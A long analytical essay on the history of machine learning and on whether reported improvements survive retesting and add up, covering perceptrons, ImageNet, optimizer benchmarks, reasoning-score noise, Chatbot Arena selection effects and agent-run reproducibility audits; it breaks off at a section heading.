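### 1969: the verdict on perceptrons

Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, from the late 1950s, was an early neural network, and its best-known form had a single layer of adjustable weights. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what such machines cannot do. A small example shows the difficulty. "Exclusive or" should give 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose a single artificial neuron has weights a and b, and outputs 1 when its weighted total exceeds a threshold t. Getting all four combinations of inputs right requires

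t ≥ 0, a > t, b > t and a + b ≤ t.

But if a and b both exceed t, their sum exceeds 2t, which is at least t because t isn't negative, so no choice of weights can meet all the conditions. An extra layer removes the problem. One of its neurons fires when at least one input is 1, another fires when both are, and the output neuron fires when only the first of these is on.

The sociologist Mikel Olazaran interviewed Minsky, Papert and about forty others for his doctoral thesis on the episode, *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991). He found that researchers read the proofs as a verdict on neural networks in general, although the proofs covered only single-layer networks. On networks with more layers, Minsky and Papert had offered only a pessimistic "intuitive judgement". David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, objected in a 1970 review that no perceptron enthusiast would consider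 the single-layer machine typical. By then hardly anyone was paying attention to such objections, and DARPA had already chosen symbolic AI. In 1976 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon cited the absence of competing theories as evidence for the symbolic approach.

Olazaran holds that arguments like this end when one side has gathered more allies and resources, and that the winner's technical superiority is a result of winning and can't be the cause. His own evidence suggests that this goes too far. Two of the main groups, at Stanford University and the Stanford Research Institute, had abandoned neural networks before *Perceptrons* came out, and nobody had a good way to train networks with several layers. The field had a real technical reason to doubt neural networks, but no reason to stop looking for a solution. Paul Werbos, who developed a method close to backpropagation in the 1970s, met resistance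 to the idea of using it on neural networks.

David Rumelhart and his colleagues, who revived neural network research in the 1980s, arrived at backpropagation by generalizing a rule for single-layer networks that Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff had devised before the controversy. The losing side's work thus became a foundation about twenty years later. In a later article, Olazaran adds that people rewrote the official history of the debate after the revival.

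### 2012: ImageNet

The ImageNet competition asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Dotan and Milli (2020) recount in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* that nobody entered a deep network in 2010 or 2011, when the best error rate was 25.8%. In 2012 the only deep network in the contest, AlexNet, had an error rate of 16.4%, about ten percentage points lower than the runner-up's. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks.

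Dotan and Milli ask why this result persuaded the field to adopt deep networks when earlier ones had not. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the previous sixteen months, with much less effect. One difference was dataset size, with about 1.5 million images in ImageNet's 2010 contest and fewer than 20,000, in 20 categories, in the better-established PASCAL contest. Dotan and Milli argue that the field changed its standards along with its methods, as researchers began to judge methods by how well they did with huge amounts of data and computation, conditions that suit deep networks.

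They conclude that ImageNet didn't straightforwardly show that deep learning was better. That seems right about machine learning as a whole, but it understates the result. The organizers had set the task and the scoring before any deep network entered, and researchers using other methods had already accepted the contest and won it for two years under the same rules. The change in standards does help explain why researchers then dropped those methods almost everywhere, including on problems where data was scarce.

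### What survived

The first argument for continuity is that some techniques much older than the 2012 reversal are still in use. Backpropagation, for example, trains essentially every large neural network, including all the leading language models.

Convolution, which dates from around 1980, slides one small set of weights across an image, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Sutton himself says modern vision systems kept it. OpenAI's speech recognizer Whisper passes sound through two convolutional layers before its transformer, and many image generators use convolution to turn their internal numbers into pixels.

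Temporal-difference learning, which Sutton formalized in 1988, lets a program learn from its own later predictions without waiting for the final result. If V is the program's estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation, it updates the estimate after each step:

new V(now) = V(now) + α × [reward + γ × V(next) − V(now)]

Here α is the learning rate, and γ discounts later rewards. Suppose a game program estimates its chance of winning at 50% and, one move later, at 60%. With α at 0.1 and no discounting, it raises the earlier estimate to 51%. Proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm for training language models on human feedback, usually uses the quantity in square brackets to measure whether a piece of text turned out better than expected.

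Tree search, which works through possible moves and the replies to them, is as old as AI research. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, still uses a form of search from the 1950s, now with a small neural network to score positions. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches through possible steps of a mathematical proof, and a neural network suggests which steps to try.

These are all techniques that don't depend on a particular theory of intelligence. Much of what disappeared was knowledge about a subject, such as rules about bacteria or descriptions of grammar, written in a form that only one kind of program could use.

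### A 1989 network with 2022 techniques

Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, tested continuity directly in 2022. He rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had described in 1989, which read handwritten digits from postal codes and was probably the first practical use of a network trained entirely by backpropagation. The original took three days to train on a workstation. Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. He then applied later techniques one after another, without enlarging the network:

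| Version | Errors on 2,007 test digits | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 paper | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 4.09% |
| Modern loss function | 87 | 4.38% |
| Also a modern optimizer | 72 | 3.59% |
| Also shifting the training images by up to a pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
| Also dropout and a simpler neuron rule | 32 | 1.59% |

Dropout switches off random neurons during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Together, the later techniques removed about 60% of the copy's errors. Using the 1989 methods with seven times as much training data removed only about a third. Combining the later techniques with the larger dataset brought the errors down to 24, so the extra data added little once the new techniques were in place.

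The comparison with 1989 is approximate. The original digits appear to be lost, so Karpathy used shrunken images from a later collection, and he had to guess at details that the paper left out. But the network's basic design needed no change after 33 years, and techniques developed mostly on much larger networks worked on this tiny one. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023) turned the exercise into a lesson for students. The main weakness of the test is that Karpathy chose an ancestor of the method that won, and later techniques such as dropout could not improve a rule-based system like MYCIN.

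### Researchers who kept to their old work

If the shift to deep learning made earlier expertise worthless, researchers who stuck with theirs should have done worse. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS between 2003 and 2012. For each year up to 2022, they scored from 0 to 100 how closely each researcher's new papers at these conferences resembled their earlier ones. They measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of other papers from the same conference and year.

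After 2012, papers ranked about 1.8 percentile points lower for every 10 points of extra similarity, in a comparison of each researcher's own years that allowed for past performance and collaborators. The penalty was close to zero until 2015, then grew to about 2.8 points by 2022. Persistent researchers also published about 0.28 more papers a year for the same 10 points. The decline of old topics accounted for only about a fifth of the penalty, since persistent researchers were cited less than others working on the same topic in the same year. Researchers who had been the most productive changed direction least.

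A loss of two or three percentile points is small for what people call a revolution. It is also uncertain, because when Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the difference in impact was only about one point and could have been due to chance. Most researchers had intermediate similarity scores of 25 to 50, so they changed a lot but kept some connection to their earlier work. The study provides little evidence about those who left. In 2012, 1,398 researchers from the group published at the two conferences, compared with 588 in 2015, although those who left were mostly junior or less productive and had not been unusually persistent.

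### The age of cited papers

Citations also show how far back researchers reach. *Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta and colleagues, 2023) examined about 71,500 papers on language processing and found that 62% of the work those papers cited came from the previous five years and only 17% was more than ten years old. The typical age of a cited paper rose from 1990 to 2014 and then began to fall. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) found that papers cited at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 were about five years old on average. Industry-funded papers cited only slightly newer work (4.8 years) than papers with no declared funding (5.0).

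Not all sciences show this trend. Nguyen and Eger (2024), in *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, compared about 300,000 papers from 15 fields on the preprint server arXiv. Between 2013 and 2022, the average age of cited work fell from 10.9 to 6.2 years in natural language processing and from 10.9 to 7.6 in machine learning. But it rose from 14.9 to 17.2 in a branch of mathematics and from 10.3 to 13.7 in a branch of particle physics. Even within computer science, papers on algorithms cited slightly older work than before.

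Nguyen and Eger think this reflects the speed of AI research rather than forgetfulness, and arithmetic supports their view. The number of language-processing papers on the server grew about 32-fold in nine years, doubling roughly every 1.8 years. At that rate, an author who picked references at random from everything posted would cite papers about 2.6 years old on average. The server grew faster than the field because more researchers began posting there, but authors still seem to cite older papers than they would by choosing at random.

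Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) disagree in *Citation Amnesia*. They studied 20 fields from 1980 to 2023 and found that many had begun to cite old work less, with the sharpest fall in language processing. They say the fall remains after they adjust for the number of papers. But their adjustment doesn't rule out growth as the cause. It divides the average age of cited work by a figure that rises with the number of papers, so a growing field would show a fall even if its authors' citation habits stayed the same.

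A low citation age can also be a sign of success, since researchers don't cite the original papers on backpropagation each time they train a network. A more worrying case is when researchers in a new subfield ignore an older one that worked on the same problem. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) describes this happening with reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers during training. Researchers on evaluation metrics had been studying how to score text automatically for much longer. The average cited paper was 3.6 years old in work on reward models and 5.0 years old in work on metrics.

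### Is the bitter lesson a lasting result?

If Sutton is right, the history of AI has produced at least one general finding, about which kinds of work will last. Wilkes had earlier applied similar reasoning when he decided to stay out of optimum coding because better hardware was coming, a decision he described in 1968. Sutton complains that the field "still" hasn't learned the lesson, which suggests that for fifty years each generation had to rediscover it.

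Sutton's rule has fared better since 2019. He wrote before the scaling laws of 2020 and the largest language models, so their success was a case he had not used to form the rule. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites a study that found strong adherence to the lesson's principles in twenty years of papers from a leading computer vision conference. It also cites reinforcement learning experiments in which general techniques for stabilizing training beat improvements designed specifically for that field.

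The rule is still imprecise. Sutton doesn't say how long "the long run" is, so a defender can always say that a successful hand-built method hasn't been overtaken yet. In *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, the economist Brad DeLong (2025) asks where the rule stops applying. He accepts that computation plus general methods keeps winning, but only on problems that are enough like search and learning, and nobody has defined which problems those are.

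Convolution builds in human knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it appears in an image, and it has lasted for more than forty years. When Karpathy replaced his convolutional network with a transformer of about the same size, which has much less of that knowledge built in, the transformer did worse. With far more data and computation, transformers have matched or beaten convolutional networks on many image tasks. That fits Sutton's claim about the long run, but a researcher with only 7,291 digits to train on would have been wrong to follow his advice.

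## Whether reported improvements survive retesting

Sutton's rule is about which methods win over decades, but a researcher deciding what to build on this year has to rely on the gains in recent papers. The four views imply different results when somebody retests those gains. If Rahimi was right about alchemy, many gains should vanish or turn out to have a different cause from the one in the paper. Defenders of shared tests expect scores to change but the ranking of methods to stay the same. If a predictive theory is forming, gains should change in a regular way with model size and data. And if each generation replaces the last one's work, refinements should matter less as computers get faster. More than one of these can be true, because a ranking can stay the same even when the explanation for it is wrong.

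### How a false gain arises

Scores vary from one training run to the next because each run starts from its own random seed, a number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the examples. Suppose a method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A team renames the method, changes nothing, runs it ten times and reports the best run. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean:

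apparent gain ≈ 1.54 × 0.5 ≈ 0.77 points

If two methods are equally good and their scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of ten runs of the new method will typically beat the old method's average by about 0.77 points. With a hundred runs, the gap would be about 1.25 points. Comparing averages solves most of the problem. The mean of ten runs is typically off by only 0.5/√10, or 0.16 points, and the difference between two such means by about 0.22, so chance alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.77 between averages.

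Few teams deliberately select lucky results. But trying ten versions of an idea and keeping the highest-scoring one has the same effect, and most researchers would consider that a normal part of development.

Badly tuned baselines are another common source of false gains. Researchers may spend weeks tuning their own method, then run the older one with the settings from its original paper. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) covers methods for data such as molecules and social networks. It found that 67.1% of the papers it analyzed included at least one score significantly below one that another paper had already reported for the same method. McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers from physics and engineering that claimed machine learning could solve certain equations faster than standard numerical methods. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026),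 60 of the 76 understated how well the numerical methods perform.

Test questions that leak into the training data inflate scores. Choosing which results to publish can also make a new method look better than it is. If two equally good methods are compared on ten datasets, each will win on about five by luck, and a paper that shows only the new method's five wins will make it seem consistently better.

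### Early retests

In 2019 Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried to reproduce 18 papers that used neural networks to recommend films or products to users. According to *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis*, they could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort, and better-tuned baselines could beat six of those seven.

A year later Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together so that people can search for them. Papers had often claimed twice the accuracy of methods more than ten years old. Musgrave and his colleagues gave about a dozen methods the same network and tuned them all the same way, without using the test set. Most then scored about the same, and the old methods were close behind the new ones.

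Improvements in image classification held up much better. In 2019, Recht, who had shared the alchemy speech with Rahimi, worked with colleagues to test models on new photographs, collected by following ImageNet's original instructions as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models mostly kept their ranking, and each point gained on the old photographs corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. In 2024, Salaudeen and Hardt built ImageNot, a dataset as large as ImageNet but with different categories and much noisier labels. They retrained the main network designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

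Two differences probably explain why ImageNet's results held up. The best and worst models that Recht's team tested were more than twenty points apart, so an error of a point or two could only change the order of models with similar scores. His team also ran each model as its own developers had trained it, so nobody was comparing their own carefully tuned model with a competing one they had tuned less.

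### Optimizers that promised to halve the cost of training

Most developers train language models with AdamW, a variant of the Adam optimizer. At least eight papers have proposed replacements with claimed speedups of about two times. Hardly any developers have switched, even though a real speedup of that size would save a lot of money. The main training run accounted for over 95% of the cost of DeepSeek V3, for example, a large Chinese model.

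In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten other optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained each model on one to eight times the Chinchilla ratio of twenty tokens per parameter. They measured speedup by how much training data each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. An optimizer that needs 10 billion tokens where AdamW would need 14 billion has a speedup of 1.4.

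The team spent most of its effort on tuning. For every optimizer, including AdamW, they changed one hyperparameter at a time, kept the change if the loss fell by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change helped. This took too much compute for the largest models, so they fitted formulas for how the best settings change with model size and data, and extrapolated. They checked the extrapolated settings against a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, and the settings came within 0.003 of the best loss.

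The largest measured speedup was 1.4 times, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the speedup was about 1.1 times, and the faster training no longer improved the models' average score on a set of standard benchmarks.

Much of the speedup that disappeared on retesting had come from poorly tuned baselines. Several of the earlier papers had copied AdamW's settings from the GPT-3 recipe, in which the learning rate is far too low for a model of 100 million parameters. Correcting the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast, which is as large a speedup as had been claimed for most of the new optimizers. The developers of one of them, Soap, had tuned their baseline separately and claimed a speedup of only 1.4 times, the closest claim to what Wen and colleagues measured.

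Giving every optimizer identical settings would also have been unfair. For example, the best value for weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero during training, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and about 0.1 for AdamW. Comparing optimizers before training ends is also misleading, because their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate falls toward the end.

The advantage of optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a table and adjust them together did hold up on the smaller models. Muon, Soap and Kron all work this way, and all three beat every optimizer that adjusts each weight separately, as AdamW does. An earlier open competition had also favored this family. Within it, Muon was best with little data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times Chinchilla's ratio. Semenov and colleagues ran a similar comparison at about the same time and ranked Muon below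 two of the weight-by-weight optimizers. Wen and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the much smaller batches in that comparison.

It is not settled that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrinks as models grow. A formula fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, but this extrapolates to a model six times larger than any in the study. The developers of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, used a version of Muon. Muon's advantage also grew with the amount of training data, and many developers train on far more than twenty tokens per parameter.

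In 2021, Schmidt and colleagues retested an earlier set of optimizers and found that unequal tuning could explain most of the claimed speedups. Four years later, the next set of papers had the same fault, but the methods for checking their claims had improved. Wen and colleagues could run their comparison only because they had Chinchilla's ratio to decide how much data to use and earlier work on how hyperparameters scale.

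### Reasoning scores on thirty questions

Reasoning models write out a long solution before they answer. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many groups published ways to improve small reasoning models with reinforcement learning, usually by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. They often reported scores on AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions a year, so one extra correct answer adds 3.3 percentage points.

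Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, first measured how much the same model's score varies. Because models write their answers partly at random, scores on small tests had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across runs. Moving a model to a different computer cluster changed its AIME score by up to 8 points. One model scored 22.2% with one scoring program and 17.7% with another.

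They then retested the published models under uniform conditions, with settings tuned for each model. The table shows some of the models' average scores in percent, over ten runs for AIME and three for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1, reinforcement learning | 28.9 | 21.3 | 85.1 |
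| FastCuRL, reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR, reinforcement learning | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B (starting point) | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| Oat-Zero, reinforcement learning | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (starting point) | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| OpenThinker, imitation | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

R1-Distill is a small model already trained on solutions written by the full-sized R1. The Open-RS project had reported gains of 10 to 15% over it on several tests, but those gains disappeared in the retest. Reinforcement learning helped models without such training much more. Oat-Zero gained 15 points on MATH500, although its AIME gain was limited to the 2024 questions, which suggests some fitting to a familiar test.

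The most dependable gains came from imitation, in which a model trains directly on a stronger model's worked solutions. OpenThinker's score more than doubled on AIME 2024 and more than tripled on AIME 2025.

Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant gains over the small R1-Distill model. This seems a little harsh. They point out that the improvements lie within the range of R1-Distill's scores, but those scores come from single runs, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. FastCuRL beat the model it was trained from on all six of their tests, and its lead on AIME 2024 is more than three times the uncertainty in that lead from run-to-run variation. It is probably a better model, though by less than a single good run would suggest. The retest covers only small public models, so it has no bearing on how well reinforcement learning works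 at the scale of a leading company.

Chandak and colleagues found a different fault that year in seven papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, the papers reported much lower scores for the untrained models than other people had, which made the training look more effective than it was.

### Choosing the best of 27 models

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions. Visitors type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where the gap between models A and B gives the chance that A wins:

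chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning 64% of the votes, and a lead of 17 points only 52%.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied records of about two million of these contests and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published the score of only one. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before it released Llama 4. This repeats the best-of-ten problem on a leaderboard that journalists and investors follow.

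To see how much luck could raise a score, the team entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both candidates for release, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena objected that the two copies' margins of error overlap, so the difference between their scores is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can discard the lower score still benefits from the noise. LMArena also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for.

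The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates the benefit at about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and LMArena replied that the result depends entirely on how much variation the simulation's designers assumed. LMArena estimates a benefit of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes come in.

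The two copies had margins of error of about 20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. As a rough check, the bell-curve calculation then puts the best of 27 identical copies about 20 points too high, much closer to LMArena's figure than to 100. Larger jumps require versions that really differ. The winner is then better at pleasing Arena's voters, but may not be better at anything else. When Singh and colleagues trained a model partly on Arena conversations, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks.

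Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, complained that the organizers' first replies did not address the main point, that the rules encourage companies to enter dozens of versions and hide the ones that score poorly. LMArena has since said that if a developer tests more than ten versions at once, it will mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive. Singh and colleagues also have an interest in the dispute, since several of them, as they disclose, work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

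Even without private testing, the top of this ranking is fragile. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) shows that removing 0.003% of the votes can change which models lead. The researchers chose those votes for maximum effect, so this is a worst case. The ImageNet models were much further apart, so nobody could reorder them that way.

### What AI agents found when they reran a conference

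Retesting used to depend on a few patient people. Edward Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine learning papers without using their authors' code, and by 2019 he had succeeded with 162. The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* explains that he avoided the code because it may contain a bug that helps the result, and anyone who reruns it will get the bug as well. If nobody can reproduce a result from the paper alone, the paper may also have left out what made the method work.

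In 2026, AI agents made much larger checks possible. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to test 2,226 papers from that year's conference. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers. The agents fully reproduced 266 papers, or 12%. At least one claim turned out false or contested in 23% of the papers, and independent teams reached conflicting results on 242.

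A company called SAI set out to check only the 168 papers that ICML had chosen for talks, fewer than 1% of submissions. It completed 105 of the checks, according to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news article. It reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight. These counts are out of 92 papers with at least five testable claims, according to 程 (2026) in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*. One paper's main selling point was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the version its authors released had trained 6.31%.

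These figures are not failure rates for the papers' claims, because many of SAI's failures came from missing files, outdated software or models that their owners had withdrawn. Agents also make many mistakes. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gave four agents one result to reproduce from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Even when a paper's authors had released their code, data and trained model, the best agent succeeded only 41% of the time. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of the available computing time, so most of the agents stopped early. The agents were also mostly small or inexpensive models, and stronger ones would probably do better.

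Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, asked authors what their code was supposed to reproduce before the agent ran it. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, for instance because the data were private or the full experiment took too long. But three of the 48 successful checks revealed something that needed fixing. Dong and colleagues also mention that the organizers of the ICML event withdrew one claim that a result was false after finding that the agent had compared running times in different units.

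The errors people confirmed are better evidence than the percentages. Abid lists a flawed theorem about robustness, experiments too short for a counterexample to appear, and scores distorted by the padding tokens added to short texts. Authors have acknowledged several of these errors and begun to correct them.

### Large gains, small gains and explanations

A gain tends to survive retesting when it is several times larger than the variation between runs and the older method has been tuned equally. OpenThinker's gains met both conditions, as did the large gains between generations of ImageNet models. Neither an improvement of a point or two from a single run nor a ten-point lead on Chatbot Arena is reliable enough to build on. Rankings hold up better than scores, as Hardt says, but mainly when the competitors are far apart. Muon and Soap swapped places when the amount of data changed, so a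 ranking of close competitors should include the conditions under which it holds.

Researchers' explanations for their gains have a poor record, and critics have the stronger case on this point. Batch normalization and Chinchilla's correction to the earlier scaling law both worked, but not for the stated reasons. Sometimes the code doesn't do what the paper describes. Iversen, Nasri and colleagues, in *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, had an agent compare 87 randomly chosen papers with their code. The agent reported 609 discrepancies, mostly missing code or code that didn't match the text. Eleven researchers checked 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% of them incorrect.

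A paper may also credit a sophisticated model with results that a simple one can achieve. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 36 prediction tasks from studies in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell* journals that had each introduced a new deep learning method, and had a language model write simple alternatives. The median simple method closed 95.5% of the gap between a trivial guess and the deep network. If the guess scored 50 and the network 90, for example, the simple method would score about 88. In 12 of the studies, the typical simple method did at least as well as the network. The average share of the gap closed was lower, at 85.7%, so on some tasks the deep network kept a substantial lead.

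## Whether separate improvements add up

An improvement can be confirmed by every retest and still add nothing for someone who already uses a different one. Suppose ten papers each describe a change that makes training 10% more efficient. If the changes are independent, using all ten multiplies efficiency by 1.1^10, or about 2.6. If they all correct the same weakness, the first one an engineer adopts gives 10% and the other nine give nothing. Testing one change against an ordinary baseline can't show which case is closer to the truth, or whether the gain will hold in a model a thousand times larger.

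### Ten years of search papers and forty Transformer modifications

Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues (2009), in *Improvements that don't add up*, collected a decade of published results on document search, where a program ranks documents by how well they match a query. Researchers in this field tested their methods on the same document collections, so scores from different papers were comparable. Dozens of papers reported improvements between 1998 and 2008, but Armstrong, Zobel and colleagues, in *Relative Significance is Insufficient*, report no overall gain in that period. Nobody noticed because most researchers had compared their method only with their own baseline. This counts against the view that shared tests are a sufficient foundation, since researchers had them but did not routinely start from the best existing system.

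In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang and colleagues (2021) asked why hardly anyone used the many published modifications to the Transformer. They implemented more than 40 of them in the same codebase and found that most gave no improvement there.

*Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with 19 newer modifications and a model of 1.2 billion parameters. The standard Transformer averaged 48.3% on twelve tests, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points between runs. Six modifications scored higher and six scored lower by more than chance would easily explain, and seven made no clear difference. Only two of the six improvements passed a stricter test that accounts for the number of modifications tried. One of those two failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion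 parameters.

Zhao and colleagues also tested some combinations of changes. QK-Norm alone raised the average score by 0.5 points, and Selective Attention alone raised it by 0.4. Together they raised it by 0.2. These differences are close to the noise, so the pair may not really be worse than either change alone, but there is no sign of the 0.9-point gain expected if the improvements added up.

The comparison puts the new methods at a slight disadvantage, because Zhao and colleagues used the same optimizer settings for all of them. The modification that failed at the larger size might have worked with a lower learning rate. Still, a change that helps only after researchers retune everything around it is hard to combine with other people's changes.

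### Putting the old parts back

Many forecasts treat algorithmic progress as steady compounding. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Their method doesn't show which innovations produced this gain. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total from the gains due to individual innovations.

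In one experiment, researchers started with a modern Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Each time, they retuned the learning rate and measured how much more compute the network needed to reach a fixed loss. It needed 1.87 times as much when it normalized the numbers after each of its main steps instead of before, 1.67 times with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, 1.44 times with an older way of encoding word order, and 1.17 times with an older rule for computing each neuron's output. Changing the learning rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

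Then they put back four old components at once. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted that the modern network would be 3.55 times as efficient as this older version, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern network with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the Transformer. An LSTM processes a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at every earlier token. Multiplying the estimates predicted that the modern network would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9.

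Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy with cars. A Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because it doesn't fit the parts around it. Testing it in the modern car would therefore overstate how much better the modern engine is. In the same way, an old component may perform worse in a modern network than it did among the parts it was designed for.

Some of the shortfall comes from the measurement method. The 1.33 figure comes from curves fitted to models of several sizes. In individual training runs, the four components together gave a gain of 2.7 times, much closer to the predicted 3.55. Using individual runs also lowers the gain over the LSTM from 7.9 to 5.9, so the larger gap remains.

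### Gains that grow with compute

The tested innovations therefore explain less than a tenfold gain at small scale. Adding published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token) brings the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold gain is almost 300 times larger than that.

Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing progress comes from changes whose benefit grows with compute. Suppose the loss falls as compute to the power 0.05 under an old method and 0.06 under a new one:

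old loss = C^(−0.05), new loss = C^(−0.06)

The old method needs C^(0.06/0.05), or C^1.2, units of compute to match the new method at C units, so switching to the new method is equivalent to multiplying compute by C^0.2. This multiplier is about 4 at 1,000 units and 16 at a million. It grows because people are using more compute, even though the method itself hasn't changed.

To look for such differences, the team trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, up to 29 million parameters. After they subtracted the part of the loss that no model can remove, the exponent was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern Transformer. At those exponents, each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4. The Transformer with four old components had an exponent of 0.089, so those components hardly affected how the gain grows.

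The other change whose benefit grew with scale was the Chinchilla correction. It helped small models little because the earlier advice on model size and data was nearly right for them. The team then extrapolated all the curves to the training compute of a leading 2023 model. The last column below shows each change's efficiency gain in doublings.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
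| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Innovations with a constant gain | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| Total | about 3,360× | 11.7 |

The two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency, and all the others for roughly 10%. If this is right, most of the progress in efficiency came from one new architecture, one correction to a formula, and a great deal of spending on chips, rather than from the accumulation of many small improvements.

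Such gains are also easy to miss, because a researcher who can afford only small experiments may see a modest benefit, or even a loss, from an idea that would be very valuable at a larger scale. The benefits have gone mostly to companies with large budgets. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at about 10^16 calculations, a tiny amount by current standards, algorithmic progress was perhaps 20-fold over the decade, less than the improvement in hardware.

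The extrapolation is the weak point, since 2023 compute budgets were tens of thousands of times larger than the team's biggest runs. When the team made the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger than measured, the estimated total ranged from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed at a point within the range of the experiments. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale Transformers and very little time learning to scale LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might perform closer to a Transformer. But the two changes whose benefits grow with scale made up most of the progress under every assumption the team tried.

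The "LSTM to Transformer" line in the table also involves some accumulation. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, combined attention (the mechanism for looking back at earlier tokens) from translation networks with normalization layers and an optimizer from other recent work. The change replaced one architecture with another, but it was much less of a replacement of the ideas inside them.

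### A contest in which every record starts from the last

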